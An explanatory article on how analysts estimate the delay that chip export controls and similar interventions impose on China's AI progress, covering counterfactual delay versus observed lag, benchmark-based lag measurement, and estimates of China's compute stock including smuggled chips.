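# How Well Analysts Can Estimate the Delay That Interventions Impose on a Rival's AI Progress

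## What it means to say that an intervention cost a rival time

A delay estimate is a figure, in months or years, for how much later a rival reaches some capability because another party deliberately hindered it. Governments and commentators attach such figures to chip bans, sanctions, sabotage and research pauses, usually by claiming that the measure "set back" the rival by a year or two. Policy can depend on these figures. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 Rhodium Group note on American technology controls, Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds describe a camp, including the AI company Anthropic, which holds that the United States can risk slowing its own most advanced AI work only if China slows at the same time. Anyone who accepts that argument needs to know how many months the controls delay China.

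An *intervention* is any deliberate act that slows a programme. The main kind in AI is the export control, a legal rule that forbids selling named goods, software or know-how abroad, or requires a licence to do so. The US Commerce Department also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations to which firms may not export controlled goods without a licence. Its stated policy for many of them is to presume refusal, but it has still granted many licences. Other interventions act on people (limits on visas or on working for a rival's firms), on equipment (sabotage, air strikes) or on a whole economy, as the Cold War embargoes on the Soviet bloc did. A pause or moratorium is also an intervention, although the party it slows has often agreed to it. Since 2018 the largest intervention in AI has been the American attempt to restrict China's access to advanced chips. Its stated aims, according to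 the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), include slowing China's development of competitive capabilities in chips, computing and AI.

### Lag and delay

People often confuse two quantities when they make claims about setbacks. Let c be a level of capability, such as a given score on a test of AI models or the ability to mass-produce a given kind of chip. The first quantity, the *lag* at c, is how long after the leader the rival reaches c. Anyone who can date both events can observe the lag. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates that Chinese models have lagged American ones by an average of seven months since 2023.

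The *delay* at c is how much later the rival reaches c than it would have without the intervention:

D(c) = T₁(c) − T₀(c)

Here T₁(c) is the date the rival reaches c with the intervention in place, and T₀(c) is the date it would have reached c without it. Only T₁ can be observed, because T₀ belongs to the *counterfactual*, the course events would have taken without the intervention.

An invented case shows how much this leaves open. A leader reaches three successive levels of capability a year apart. A rival, under an export control throughout, reaches each level seven months after the leader.

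| Level | Leader | Rival | Lag | Rival without the control, if a steady follower | Delay | Rival without the control, if catching up | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jan 2024 | Aug 2024 | 7 months | Aug 2024 | 0 | Jun 2024 | 2 months |
| 2 | Jan 2025 | Aug 2025 | 7 months | Aug 2025 | 0 | Apr 2025 | 4 months |
| 3 | Jan 2026 | Aug 2026 | 7 months | Aug 2026 | 0 | Jan 2026 | 7 months |

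Both counterfactuals fit the same record. The steady follower worked from the leader's published methods and would have trailed by seven months anyway, so the control did not delay it. The rival that was catching up would have drawn level in January 2026, so by then the control had delayed it by seven months. The delay can also be longer than the observed lag. If a rival would have been five months ahead of the leader but instead trails by seven, it has been delayed by a year. The delay can be negative if the rival was heading for a ten-month lag and the shortage pushed it into more economical methods that reduced the lag to seven.

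The delay equals the observed lag minus the lag that would have existed without the intervention, but only if the intervention doesn't change the leader's own timeline, and it may. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), a commentary on the controls since 2018, includes a counterfactual for SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. Without American pressure, SMIC would have received its first top-grade lithography machine in 2019. It would probably have bought many more, and the Chinese state would probably have added money. SMIC would then have become a far larger producer of advanced AI chips than any firm except Taiwan's TSMC, and Western firms, expecting lower profits, would have invested less. The first step is well documented and the later ones are informed guesses. The last step, lower Western investment, would have changed the leader's path too.

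An intervention can delay some capabilities more than others. According to the same commentary, the controls severely slowed Chinese chipmaking, did little to the quality of Chinese AI models, and may have limited how widely Chinese firms can offer those models to users. A single figure for the "delay to Chinese AI" would average these three different effects.

### Delays that fade, hold or grow

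An estimate of the delay also needs a date or a capability level, because the delay can change as a programme goes on. In a one-off delay, the rival loses time once and later makes it up. For example, a firm that loses a plant to sabotage might reach the next capability level six months late, the one after that three months late, and the third on time. In other cases the lag persists. The rival moves at the leader's pace but from further back, so it reaches every later level late by about the same amount.

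The lag grows over time when an intervention slows the rival's pace. If the leader needs twelve months to reach each new level and the rival needs fifteen, a rival that starts seven months behind is ten months behind after one level and nineteen after four. "Set back by a year" describes a persistent loss well enough, but it overstates a one-off delay once the rival has made up the lost time, and it understates a lag that has kept growing since the estimate.

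American officials wanted a delay that would grow over time. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, called for "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI. *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide by Barath Harithas and Andreas Schumacher from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes the rules that followed as designed to wear down China's AI capabilities over time. Harithas's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, also from CSIS, gives the timing. In the near term, China can gather enough chips from various sources to match the largest American training runs, which then used about 100,000. Later, if a single leading model needs millions of chips, China will not be able to gather enough this way. On this view the delay is close to zero at first and large by about 2030, so a few years of small observed effects would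 neither refute nor support it. The prediction also depends on the demand for chips continuing to grow as it has.

### Chips, compute and AI models

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its *weights*. Developers set the weights by *training* the model, which means running it on huge amounts of data and adjusting the weights to improve its outputs. Running the finished model to answer users is *inference*. Both consist mainly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and an *AI chip* is a processor that does many of these multiplications at once. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed for drawing images. The American company Nvidia dominates the market.

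*Compute* is the processing power available for training and running models. It matters because developers have found that larger training runs produce more capable models, an empirical regularity they call *scaling laws*. Harithas estimates that training GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, took roughly 25,000 GPUs. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the computing demand of large models doubles every six to ten months. A rival with a fixed stock of chips would therefore fall behind quickly unless it found ways to do more with each chip. Inference also needs compute, and needs more with each additional user.

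American rules rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. A chip that does 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800.

Nvidia designs its chips but relies on a *foundry*, a company that manufactures other firms' designs, to make them. TSMC is the leading foundry, and SMIC is the leading Chinese one. Generations of manufacturing technology are called *process nodes* and have names in nanometres. A smaller number means a more advanced process and, generally, faster and more efficient chips. Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch firm ASML sells EUV machines, at over $100 million each. Older deep ultraviolet machines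 can print somewhat finer patterns than they were designed for through *multi-patterning*, which builds one fine pattern from several coarser exposures but adds manufacturing steps. SMIC reached the 7-nanometre node this way. AI chips also need *high-bandwidth memory*, stacks of memory close to the processor that supply data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle.

### From a withheld input to lost time

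Every estimate of delay follows the same steps, even if the analyst doesn't spell them out. The intervention withholds an input, the shortage lowers the rival's capability, and the rival adapts. An error at any step carries through to the final number of months.

The first link, from a rule to a shortage, is weaker than the text of the rule suggests. A firm can redesign a product to fall just under a legal limit, smugglers can bring in banned products, and a company can restructure to avoid a blacklist. In November 2020 Huawei, the Chinese electronics group on the Entity List, sold its Honor phone business to a state-backed consortium. The Commerce Department did not list Honor, which resumed its partnerships with American suppliers. Even listed firms can go on buying under licence. According to the Congressional Research Service, the department reportedly approved over $100 billion of exports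 for Huawei and SMIC between November 2020 and April 2021. In the same report, the service notes that new controls take time to prepare, and that the warning may let Chinese firms stockpile. An analyst who measures the delay from the day of the rule may therefore include a period when the rival was not yet short of anything.

At the second link, the analyst has to explain how a shortage lowers capability. National totals can mislead here. Harithas estimated that the United States would have about three times as many AI chips as China at the end of 2025, but argued that the decisive question was whether China could concentrate enough chips in one laboratory. A shortage may also affect inference first. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, it had to restrict access to its service, presumably because it had too few chips to run the model.

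Adaptation is the hardest link to forecast. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) lists the forms it has taken in China: hardware that complies with the export rules, models that need less compute, and better software. Some adaptations persist after the shortage ends. According to CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, the controls clearly accelerated Beijing's long-standing drive to make its own chips, and that drive could shorten later delays.

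A rival can shorten the delay from an intervention by adapting to it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models a developer withholding a powerful AI model from other parties, each of which may find a substitute by several routes, such as theft, its own research or a foreign product. If the routes are independent and route j succeeds at a constant rate λⱼ per year, the expected wait for the first success is 1/(λ₁ + λ₂ + …) years. The same formula can be applied to chips. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company can get adequate compute from domestic makers at a rate of 0.5 per year, by renting abroad at 0.3 and by smuggling at 0.2. Its average wait is one year. Closing the rental route raises the average wait to 1/0.7 years, or about seventeen months, a delay of five months. But if the company responds by putting more effort into domestic supply and raises that rate to 0.7,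 the wait falls to 1/0.9 years, or a little over thirteen months, and the delay shrinks to just over one month.

In practice, one crackdown can close several routes together, so routes are not independent, and their rates change over time. The model still shows that delay depends on the actor and the capability. The same measure may delay a well-funded laboratory with many routes by weeks and stop a university group for years.

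### The American chip measures

The interventions at the centre of the US–China case came in steps, and some later steps loosened earlier ones.

- 2018–19: The Dutch government licensed ASML to ship an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, reportedly SMIC. American officials could not block the sale directly, because American parts made up too little of the machine's value, so they lobbied the Dutch. The licence expired unused on 30 June 2019 and the Dutch did not renew it, according to Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*.
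- 7 October 2022: The Commerce Department's export agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, restricted sales to China of chips that combined a TPP of at least 4,800 with fast connections to other chips, and of equipment for making advanced chips. Nvidia answered with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections.
- October 2023: In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) the agency dropped the connection-speed test and added one for performance relative to chip area. The new rule caught the A800 and H800, and Nvidia designed the weaker H20.
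- December 2024: The agency extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory and added 140 organisations to the Entity List.
- 2025: In January the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system with three tiers of countries. The Trump administration abandoned it in May. That spring it also told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence, then in August approved sales in return for 15% of the proceeds. A September rule extended the blacklists to affiliates of listed firms, and in November the government stayed it for a year with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025). In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China its second-best chip, the H200, again for a payment, as the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026)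 records.
- 15 January 2026: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the H200 decision into law. Applications to sell China chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory speed moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what its maker ships to American users.
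- 19 November 2026: A new rule took aim at Chinese firms that rent American chips in other countries, the loophole that the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives as its reason. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, puts the threshold at a combined TPP of 12 million in one data centre or a linked group, which equals 2,500 chips at the 2022 limit. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need licences, with an exception for American-owned users, and foundries face stricter checks on whose designs they make.

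Export controls have also been applied to the models themselves. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a 2026 government letter that required a licence before Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models could go to any foreign person.

Because the measures overlap, an estimate of how long "the chip controls" delayed China has to specify which rules are absent from the counterfactual. The controls have been both tightened and loosened. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the best Nvidia chip on sale in the United States outperformed the best one China could legally buy by a factor of 23.6 under the 2025 rules, and by a factor of 3.54 once the H200 became available. Estimating the delay from the October 2022 rules alone requires a counterfactual in which SMIC still has no EUV machines, while estimating the delay from the whole campaign requires one in which SMIC has had them since 2019. Two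 analysts who choose different counterfactuals can disagree by years even if they agree on every observed date.

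## Measuring how far behind a rival's models are

Analysts can also disagree about the observed dates, because an AI model is not equally capable at everything. In December 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2025) published test results for Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot had released the month before. The model solved 93% of a set of high-school competition mathematics problems, slightly more than OpenAI's GPT-5. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, it solved 40%, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5, and it trailed even Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released in May. An analyst would therefore find no lag using only the mathematics results, but a lag of at least five months using only the hacking results.

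To get a single figure, analysts combine many tests, known as *benchmarks*, into one score for each model. They then look up when the leader's models first reached the rival's score.

### Putting many tests on one scale

The simplest combined score is a weighted average, such as the 0-to-100 index published by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Someone has to choose the weights, and scaling01 (2026) points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of that index. An average also ignores difficulty, so a point gained on an easy test can count as much as a point gained on one that most models fail.

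CAISI deals with difficulty through *item response theory*, a statistical method from the design of exams. It treats each model as a student and each benchmark task as an exam question. A model has an ability θ, a task has a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a task solves it half the time. CAISI collects the results of many models on many tasks and finds the values of θ and δ that best reproduce them. This is the one-parameter version of the method, because difficulty is the only thing that distinguishes one task from another.

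The odds of success, p/(1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, δ cancels out, and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference between their abilities. CAISI scales ability so that a 400-point increase multiplies the odds by ten. CAISI (2026) scored DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model released in April 2026, at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released a day earlier, at 1260. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of success on the same task. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

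The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from which Epoch AI derives its seven-month average for China, applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. For each benchmark, Epoch estimates a difficulty D, the ability at which a model would score 50%, and a slope a, which measures how sharply scores rise with ability. A model of ability θ has an expected score of σ(a(θ − D)). Benchmarks with steeper slopes separate similar models more clearly, so they have more influence on the result. A model doesn't have to take every test. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

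According to scaling01, Anthropic has adopted the same method for its own models, and its predictions can be close to actual scores. On Anthropic's scale, Claude 3 Opus should score slightly below 50% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and it scored 50.4%.

Both methods assume that all the scores reflect a single ability. A model like Kimi K2 Thinking, which is strong in mathematics and weak in hacking, gets a value in between, so its lag in months describes neither skill well.

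### Turning a score into a date

DeepSeek-V3.2 is an example of the second step. In one version of its table, Epoch AI gave this Chinese model, released on 1 December 2025, a score of 144.60. The first models to pass that score were OpenAI's o3, at 146.76, and the smaller o4-mini, both released on 16 April 2025. The lag is the time between the two release dates, about seven and a half months.

Uncertainty in a model's score makes the estimated lag in months uncertain too. Epoch AI's interval for DeepSeek-V3.2 ran from 140.97 to 147.18, or roughly three points either side. Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. At that rate, an error of three points in the score shifts the estimated lag by 3/14 of a year, or about 2.6 months.

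Epoch also revises its scores as new test results come in. A later version of the table raised DeepSeek-V3.2 to 146.47 and o3 to 147.06. The lag stayed at seven and a half months because o3 was still the first model to score above DeepSeek-V3.2, but the margin had shrunk to 0.6 points. Even if the American scores are exact, the revised interval for DeepSeek-V3.2, 144.77 to 147.68, is wide enough to change the lag. The first model above the bottom of the interval is still o3, but the first above the top is GPT-5, released in August 2025, which would put the lag below four months.

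Such jumps occur because companies release models at intervals, so the leader's best score rises in steps and the rival's score usually falls between two of them. In the later table, DeepSeek's R1 scored 139.72 on 20 January 2025, between OpenAI's o1-mini, which scored 136.64 in September 2024, and its o1, which scored 142.67 on 17 December. R1 was about one month behind when measured against o1 and a little over four months behind when measured against o1-mini. An analyst can quote both as a range, or fit a smooth line through each country's best models and measure the horizontal distance between the lines. CAISI fits lines, and scaling01 reports both. A fitted line is less sensitive to the timing of a single release, but it would also smooth over a real break in the trend, such as a sudden catch-up.

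All these methods measure the backward-looking lag, which is how long ago the leader was at the rival's present level. The forward-looking lag, which is how long the rival will need to reach the leader's present level, can't be observed yet and has to be forecast. The two are equal only if both sides improve at the same speed. In July 2026, scaling01's trend lines put China about six months behind on the backward-looking measure, but they also implied that China would take about eleven months to match Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had announced in April. Policymakers often care about the forward-looking lag when they consider the effect of an intervention.

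### Eight months or two

Epoch's seven-month average covers lags ranging from four to 14 months. CAISI's eight-month figure is for early 2026, when DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model it had tested. CAISI compared the model to GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. The results in DeepSeek's own technical report put V4 Pro level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

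The choice of tests explains most of the difference. In CAISI's own runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro did nearly as well as GPT-5.5 on familiar public tests, scoring 90% against 96% on GPQA Diamond and 97% against 100% on a mock mathematics olympiad qualifier. The large gaps came from three other tests, for which DeepSeek had not reported results. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 46% against 79% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles whose questions are mostly secret. It scored 44% against 78% on PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, and about 32% against 71% on a collection of hard hacking challenges.

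Critics have reason to distrust this. CAISI built PortBench and hasn't published it, so outsiders can't check whether the tasks are fair or rerun them. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also writes the chip controls. It caps how much text a model may process on each agent task, and it concedes that its scores on one public programming test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its settings. It also estimated DeepSeek's hacking score from only part of the test.

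CAISI has partly addressed these concerns by committing to its list of benchmarks before it saw the results, and by reproducing DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond to check its set-up. Secrecy also has a purpose, because once a test is public, its questions can end up in a model's training data, or a developer can tune the model to that kind of question. In *How far behind are open models* (2026), Håvard Tveit Ihle and colleagues measured the effect by comparing *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download, with *closed* models, whose weights their developers keep private. They set thresholds on each of 17 benchmarks (usually every 5%) and counted the months between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to cross each one. The lag was four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones.

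Some of that difference may come from the private tests. Ihle and colleagues warn that OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark they count as private, and that testing closed models over the internet exposed some of the ARC puzzles to their developers. Both would raise the closed models' scores and lengthen the measured lag. Testers often run Chinese models on other companies' servers, and faults there would also lengthen the measured lag by lowering those models' scores. But Ihle and colleagues suspect that the lag on real work is even longer, because every developer trains on the kinds of tasks that are convenient to test.

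Epoch's index provides a check that doesn't depend on PortBench. In its later table, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 149.24, a level GPT-5 had first passed eight and a half months earlier. Two evaluators with different tests and formulas thus matched V4 Pro to the same American model, which is good evidence that its general ability was about eight months behind. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, however, puts V4 Pro 2.2 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, a weighted average, because it tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February.

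CAISI's statistical margin of error is small compared with these disagreements. If GPT-5 was near 800 points in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 was at 1260 in April 2026, the American frontier rose by about 54 points a month. CAISI's margin of 28 points either way would equal about two weeks of progress.

The same argument recurred with GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026. Z.ai placed its coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, models from April and May. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model's overall ability on par with that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

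### Kimi K3

When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, some observers thought the lag had nearly disappeared. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*, Nathan Lambert called it a true frontier model and expected it to bring open-weight models closer to the frontier than at any time since DeepSeek R1. Moonshot published 35 benchmark results. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, then a week old, on 19. But 24 of the 35 were vision and agent tasks, and scaling01 notes that the list had no serious mathematics and nothing on hacking, biology or chemistry.

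The estimates for this one model range from zero to six months.

| Measure | Source | Lag of Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's own 35 tests | Moonshot's results | About zero |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, nearest American models | scaling01 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Same index, trend lines | scaling01 | 2.9 months |
| ECI, nearest American models | scaling01 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| ECI, trend lines | scaling01 | 6.1 months |

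scaling01 had to work with a preliminary ECI score of 155.5. Epoch later scored the model at 157.33, nearly two points higher, which still left it between the same two American models, so the range of 4.4 to 5.3 months held. The two indexes also lead to opposite forecasts. On the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01's trend lines have Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027, and on the ECI they never do.

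The evidence suggests that Kimi K3 is well behind the strongest models at hacking, but it doesn't provide an estimate of the gap in months. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI, reports tests of whether models could turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the strongest models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 on both tests. The institutes based their overall hacking score for Kimi K3 on the browser test alone, so its margin of error is wider than for other models.

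### Open-weight models and hacking

Many published figures compare open-weight models with closed ones instead of Chinese models with American ones. Most of the best open-weight models since 2025 have been Chinese, so the two comparisons are close but not the same. Ihle and colleagues found that leaving out non-Chinese models changed their results little from July 2024 onward, the month the American company Meta released its open-weight Llama 3.1. Before that, Chinese models were notably further behind than open-weight models in general. This may partly explain why Epoch AI's average lag since 2023 is seven months for China, while its figures for open-weight models are lower. *Open weights vs closed weights models*, from October 2025, gives three months, and Epoch's May 2026 update, which covers models since January, gives four.

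Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind closed models. He based this on the first public closed model to reach its score, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. He used a version of the Artificial Analysis index with a fixed set of tests, because the company's main index changes its tests between versions, so its scores aren't comparable across years. But the old tests in a fixed set become too easy to separate new models. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* instead divides the history into eras, starting with 2022 to 2024, and looks at the benchmarks that mattered in each.

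Raschka's figure also depends on the day he chose. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. By 3 December no stronger open-weight model had appeared, so the lag measured that day was 93 days. A lag measured on a given day grows by a day every day until the rival's next release. Analysts comparing lags from before and after an intervention have to use the same convention for both. The lag at release is the safer choice because it doesn't depend on when the analyst measures it.

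*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry, Epoch, October 2026) puts the lag in hacking at six to seven months, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. Epoch finds a shorter lag in general ability. CAISI found the reverse for the earlier GLM-5.2, which overall matched an American model about six months old but in hacking matched one about four months old.

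The estimated lag also depends on the kind of hacking test. AISI, the British institute, judged GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6, from February, on narrow technical tasks, but only with Opus 4.5, from November, on long attacks against simulated networks. That is a lag of four to seven months. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), there were 70 narrow tasks, and the institute had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities.

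### Release dates and unreleased models

Every lag so far is measured from one public release to another. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and the published dates for o3 show how much that can matter. Epoch's table lists two dates for the model, which OpenAI announced on 20 December 2024 and released the following April. If the United States reached that level on the announcement date, DeepSeek-V3.2 was more than eleven months behind, not seven and a half. The model OpenAI announced may have differed from the one it released, so the true figure could lie in between.

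Mythos Preview raises the same problem. scaling01 estimates its ECI score at about 161, with a range of 158 to 166. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of it from 24 February 2026, and Anthropic announced it on 7 April. The first model above 161 in Epoch's table is GPT-5.5 Pro, released on 23 April. The measured lag of the first Chinese model to reach 161 will vary by up to about two months depending on which of these dates an analyst uses.

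The hidden part of the lead can also change in size. American laboratories test their models for safety more thoroughly before release, which scaling01 thinks could hide about another month of the lead. scaling01 also argues that Kimi K3 seemed to catch up because OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back stronger models while the legal position on releasing them was unclear. If so, the measured lag shrank though Chinese companies had not gained ground, and an analyst using it to judge the chip controls would have underestimated their effect. Chinese companies may also hold back finished models, and neither side publishes when training ended, so release dates are the only dates outsiders can check for both.

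### Points are not months

Some reports give only the difference in scores. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* put the best open-weight models six points behind GPT-5.5, at 54 against 60. Six points could mean a lag of two months or ten, depending on how quickly the leader was gaining points at the time. The gap also doesn't mean the models were 10% less capable, because the index has no natural unit.

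Converting points to months is rough even on Epoch's steadier scale. In May 2026, Epoch put the open-weight lag at both four months and eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. But OpenAI released those two models eight and a half months apart, and at 14 points a year, a gain of eight points would take about seven months. One likely reason for the mismatch is that the American frontier rises in steps. When analysts match a rival to the next American model above it, they treat its score as slightly higher than it is, which shortens the lag in months but leaves the difference in points unchanged.

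Converting a capability gap into a time lag also requires choosing whose pace to use. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) starts from measurements by METR, a research group that estimates the length of tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. Mozilla found that closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open-weight models could, and that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open-weight ones. A ratio of 1.74 is 0.8 of a doubling, which takes 4.4 months at the closed models' pace. This is the lag Mozilla reports. At their own pace, open-weight models would need only about three months to reach the closed models' current level.

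## Estimating how much computing power the controls withhold

To estimate the delay from chip controls, analysts first need to know how much computing power the controls withhold, which is the amount Chinese developers would have had without them minus the amount they have. The first amount can't be observed, so analysts have put most of their effort into the second. Even that is hard to count, because many of the chips entered China illegally or sit in data centres in other countries.

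Chips vary too much in power to compare by count alone, so analysts convert them into *H100-equivalents* (H100e). A chip's H100e is its peak number of 8-bit operations per second divided by that of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei's Ascend 910C, its best chip of 2025, counts as about three-quarters of an H100, and Nvidia's newer B200 as two and a half. The unit ignores memory speed and software, so it can understate or overstate a chip's usefulness. Nvidia's H20 counts as only 0.15 H100e, yet its fast memory arguably makes it better than an H100 at inference. The 910C performs worse in practice than its H100e suggests. DeepSeek's researchers put it at 60% of an H100, according to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations.

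### The stock, route by route

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from spring 2026, adds up legal imports, smuggled chips, Chinese-made chips and chips that Chinese firms rent abroad, for a total of about 2.8 million H100 equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That was about an eighth of all the compute that the leading chip designers had produced. A second ChinaTalk author, working separately, estimated how much compute China's AI workloads would need and also reached 2.8 million. The second method involved more guesswork, which weakens the agreement as evidence. ChinaTalk is confident of the total only to within a factor of ten.

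The table uses ChinaTalk's figures except for smuggling, where Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) has a later and more detailed estimate.

| Route | Central estimate (H100e) | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | ChinaTalk |
| Smuggled chips, to the end of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million | Epoch AI |
| Chinese-designed chips, including those built on TSMC silicon | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | ChinaTalk |
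| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | ChinaTalk |

The first three rows cover chips inside China and total about 2.0 million H100e. Chinese statistics give a rough check. The country had 1.59 million petaflops of AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). If that figure counts 16-bit operations, the usual Chinese convention, it equals about 1.6 million H100s. Chips that firms had bought but not yet installed, or had reason not to report, could account for the difference.

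The stock has also grown quickly. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reports that by October 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put it at 4.6 million H100e. Much of the rise since ChinaTalk's count is probably real. ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году* (2026) collects official Chinese figures, which rose by half between December and the end of July, to 2.45 million petaflops, though the December and July figures came from different agencies.

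### Legal chips

Legal imports are the best-measured part, because Nvidia and its competitor AMD are public companies and publish their sales. They were also the first place the October 2022 rule fell short. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, American officials expected the rule to leave Chinese buyers with the V100, a chip from 2017, and assumed that Nvidia would need years to design a new chip just under the limits. But Nvidia could comply without slowing its chips' arithmetic. It lowered the connection speed of finished A100 chips and sold them as the A800, and it needed only minor re-engineering to turn the H100 into the H800.

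Officials understood the problem by December 2022 but didn't close the gap until October 2023. In the meantime, by ChinaTalk's count, Chinese firms bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s, together equivalent to 155,000 H100s. During that period the controls limited the speed of connections between chips but withheld very little computing power. CSIS cites reporting that there was almost no demand for large-scale smuggling while these chips were on sale.

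The H20 was a much weaker substitute. An early estimate put legal sales at about one million in 2024. ChinaTalk's later count is 1.5 million, but it runs to April 2025, when Washington stopped the sales, so the two figures may not conflict. All those H20s amount to only 224,000 H100e, though that is still nearly half of all legal imports. They added little to China's training capacity but a good deal to its inference capacity.

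### Smuggled chips

Almost every new estimate of smuggling has been higher than the last. In 2025 Epoch AI thought that "tens of thousands" of high-performance Nvidia chips had probably reached China illegally. The Center for a New American Security then estimated 140,000 for 2024 alone, with a range from under 20,000 to nearly 800,000. ChinaTalk extended that work to the end of 2025 and got 452,000 H100e. In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated 660,000.

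Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling to China in two ways. First, it added up the public allegations of chips that went missing or left legitimate supply chains in 2024 and 2025, which came to almost 300,000 H100e. Adjusting for false allegations and undetected cases raised this to 530,000. Second, it multiplied the likely number of vendors in China by the likely volume each one sold, and got 700,000. The published figure combines the two estimates. The result depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected, which Epoch AI puts at about 25%, with a range from 10% to 80%. Nobody has measured that share for chips, so Epoch AI drew on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

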